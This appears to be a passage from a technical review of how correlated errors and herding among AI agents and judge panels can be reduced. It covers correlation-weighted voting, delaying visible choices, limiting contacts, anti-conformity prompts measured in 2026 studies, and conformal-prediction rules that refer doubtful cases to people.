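In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, called independence of clones. Under this criterion, adding a near-copy of one candidate should neither help nor hurt the others. Plurality voting fails it because similar candidates split their supporters. On an AI panel, the duplicates are often the voters, and a voting rule that meets the criterion can still give cloned voters too much power.

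One solution is to give near-duplicates less than a full vote each. Suppose m equally accurate judges have an error correlation of r with each other and none with the rest of the panel. The average with the least variance gives each of them a weight of

1 / (1 + (m − 1)r)

When votes are weighted to correct for correlation, three exact copies get a third of a vote each, and three judges with a correlation of 0.9 get 0.36 of a vote each. Suppose a panel has three copies of one model and two independent judges, each right 70% of the time. The copies always outvote the other two, so the panel is also right 70% of the time. Counting the copies as one voter raises the panel's accuracy to 78%.

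Giving less weight to correlated members works best when a few members are much more alike than the rest. In Kohli's panel, most of the judges were correlated to some degree, so there was no clear group of duplicates to discount, and weights based on the measured correlations were unstable. The weights should also depend on shared errors and not on agreement alone, or two good judges would lose influence for both being right.

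### What retraining on the same data cannot fix

Weighting can't help when every available model lacks the same knowledge. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines this limit for models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will or won't repay. The aim is to keep several lenders' models from all making the same mistake about an applicant.

Suppose one good applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose records look unlike anyone else's. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants will contain nobody from that group 37% of the time. All the models trained on such a sample may then reject its members, and retraining on the same sample won't help. Cutting that risk to 1% takes about 4,600 examples, and each further tenfold cut takes another 2,300. The paper proves that for some learning problems, whatever the method, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ)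 to keep the probability of joint failure below γ.

Retraining does help when a mistake comes from chance during training, such as random starting values, and not from the data. The paper gives a guarantee for learning methods whose predictions depend mainly on that chance. Let q be the probability that one model is wrong about an applicant. Let ρ be the highest probability that a new training sample would change the prediction if the random choices stayed the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples, the probability that k models trained on the same sample all fail is at most

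(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, this is 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples.

Such methods need so much data that giving each model a separate portion usually requires less. Separate portions make the models' failures independent, but each model has less to learn from. The theorems don't directly cover language models that share pretrained components, which the paper leaves for future work. Still, they give reason to doubt that several fine-tuned versions of one model will fill gaps in its original data.

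### Hiding or delaying other agents' choices

The simplest protection against herding is to collect every answer before showing any. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues effectively tested this in its independent worlds, where luck had little influence on the charts. A platform that has to show counts can still avoid sorting by them. Compared with showing the same kind of counts in random order, sorting increased the average divergence from independent choices by 65%, with increases for 12 of the 13 models.

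Counts can help later agents find good options that earlier ones discovered, and hiding them permanently removes that help. A compromise is to hide them until enough agents have chosen. In the kettle example, where signals are independent and 70% accurate, the majority of the first 25 hidden choices would be right about 98% of the time, so later agents could safely follow it. A herd that sees every choice from the start would be right 84.5% of the time. A delay would not help on deceptive questions. Hashemi and colleagues did not test a delay, so it is unclear how long one would need to be for language-model agents.

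### Limiting who sees whom

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) tested whether preferences spread less when agents have fewer contacts. Three agents on the same DeepSeek model each chose among five styles of reasoning, such as working step by step. Another agent picked the better of two answers, and software raised the weight of the winning style by 8% and lowered the weight of the losing style by 4%.

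In a chain, each agent was judged by only one other. Liu measured how far the agents' weights moved at each of three links and multiplied the results to get 0.013. Liu concludes that a preference almost disappears along a chain. In a fully connected group, where both other agents judged every pair of answers, all three agents concentrated slightly more on particular styles.

This is weak evidence that the layout matters, because multiplying three fractions gives a small number for almost any group. The fractions also measure how far an agent's weights moved, not whether they moved toward the other agent's preference. Evaluators that chose at random produced movements that Liu could not statistically distinguish from those produced by the real evaluators. In the fully connected group, the diversity of styles (measured by entropy) fell by only 0.9% to 1.6%.

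In four runs, having three evaluators vote reduced the movement by 69% compared with one evaluator. The evaluators had almost the same preferences, so Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than diversity. Liu did not measure whether any of these changes improved the agents' answers.

Limited contact also doesn't prevent a population from converging. In the naming game, agents met one partner at a time, yet whole populations still settled on one word. Designers can instead weaken the most prominent agents, but in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiments this helped only when those agents were unreliable.

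### Telling agents to resist their peers

An instruction to resist peer pressure is easy to add, but it can make an agent ignore good corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured both effects on 23 open-weight models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading that several peers all agreed on a different answer.

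When the peers were wrong, models switched from a right answer to the peers' answer on 22.8% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. Hussain and Nielbo define a model's resistance as the share of its right answers that it keeps, and its receptivity as the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when all the peers are right.

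They tested six methods. Reflection prompts the model to re-examine its answer, and devil's advocate adds a peer with a different wrong answer. In anchored reconsideration, the model is instructed to change its answer only for a reason it can name. In the reasoning-first method, the model works through the question before answering. The table shows the effects of these four methods in percentage points.

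| Method | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

On MMLU, reflection reduces receptivity about twice as much as it increases resistance. It therefore raises accuracy only if the agent is right and its peers are wrong more than about twice as often as the reverse. For two equally accurate agents, the two cases are equally common, however correlated their errors are. If the measured effects carried over to such a pair, reflection would make the agents less accurate. Reflection makes more sense when the peers are less reliable than the agent, or when an attacker may control some of them.

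Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that a new instruction gives the model no new evidence about who is right. Reasoning can supply some. In MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that mainly require recall, it made no clear difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo drew this distinction after seeing the overall pattern, but a second rater who knew only the written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. Reasoning also uses far more tokens, up to 2,048 instead of one.

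Adding one correct dissenter to a wrong majority reduced switching by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. Devil's advocate adds disagreement without the right answer, which may be why it had so little effect. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that giving agents a search engine or another tool for checking could raise both resistance and receptivity, but they have not tested this. Their experiments used scripted peers and only one wording of each method.

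### Referring doubtful cases to people

A system can also act on its agents' answer only when doing so seems safe and refer other cases to a person, most obviously those on which the agents disagree. On MNLI, this rule would have referred 681 of the 1,000 items in Kohli's study but missed the 29 on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the agents' stated probabilities instead. Three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every agent gives a probability for each option, and software averages them.

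The software then applies a method called conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff. It keeps every option whose average probability reaches the cutoff, which is low enough that the kept options include the right answer at least 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person decides. After the last round, the cutoff was 26% for mathematics and 0.3% for law. A law answer with an average probability of 99% would still go to a person if another option had 0.5%.

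Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,158 questions in eight subjects. After the debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer for 586 questions and on the right one for 3,434. The method left more than one option on 81.9% of the wrong answers, but also on 31.9% of the right ones. Referring those cases to people would send them about 39% of the unanimous answers. The error rate among the rest would be about 4%, compared with 14.6% among all unanimous answers.

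The method catches some unanimous errors, because agents can agree on an answer and still give some probability to another, but it misses errors that the agents share with confidence. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong answers. The agents were already right on nearly 95% of those questions, so the method had to flag few of them to meet its 95% target. In law, it flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones. When Wang and colleagues let the system act whenever only one option remained, it handled only 6.2% of law questions without a person.

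The 95% guarantee is an average over all questions, not only those on which the system acts. It requires new questions to resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. It also applies to a round chosen in advance, not to stopping as soon as one option remains. A simpler rule did nearly as well: refer any question whose leading option has an average probability below 95%. This rule referred 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

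### Mixing models when agents see each other's choices

Mixing base models might reduce herding as well as shared error, if different models respond differently to the same majority. Few experiments test this directly, and neither the song experiment nor the opinion experiments included a mixed population.

The debates run by Wang and colleagues show that mixing models doesn't prevent agreement on a wrong answer. Their three models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer on 469 of them, or 23.9%. The study didn't include a group of three agents on one model, so it doesn't show whether such a group would have done better or worse.

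Liu compared a same-model group with a mixed group on a very small scale. The test measured how much the network amplifies preferences, where 1 means no amplification. Three agents on DeepSeek scored 1.39, and a mixed group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude scored 1.30. The difference is hard to interpret because evaluators that tossed a coin scored about 1.19, and the mixed group scored 1.50 in a single run with neutral instructions. The wording of the instructions may therefore matter more than the mix of models.

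*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that agents' conformity depends on the identity of their peers. A mixed population might therefore herd differently if its agents can see which model gave each answer, so an experiment should control whether they can.

Other kinds of diversity may matter more than the mix of models, as different risk-rule settings did in the simulation of automated wealth management.
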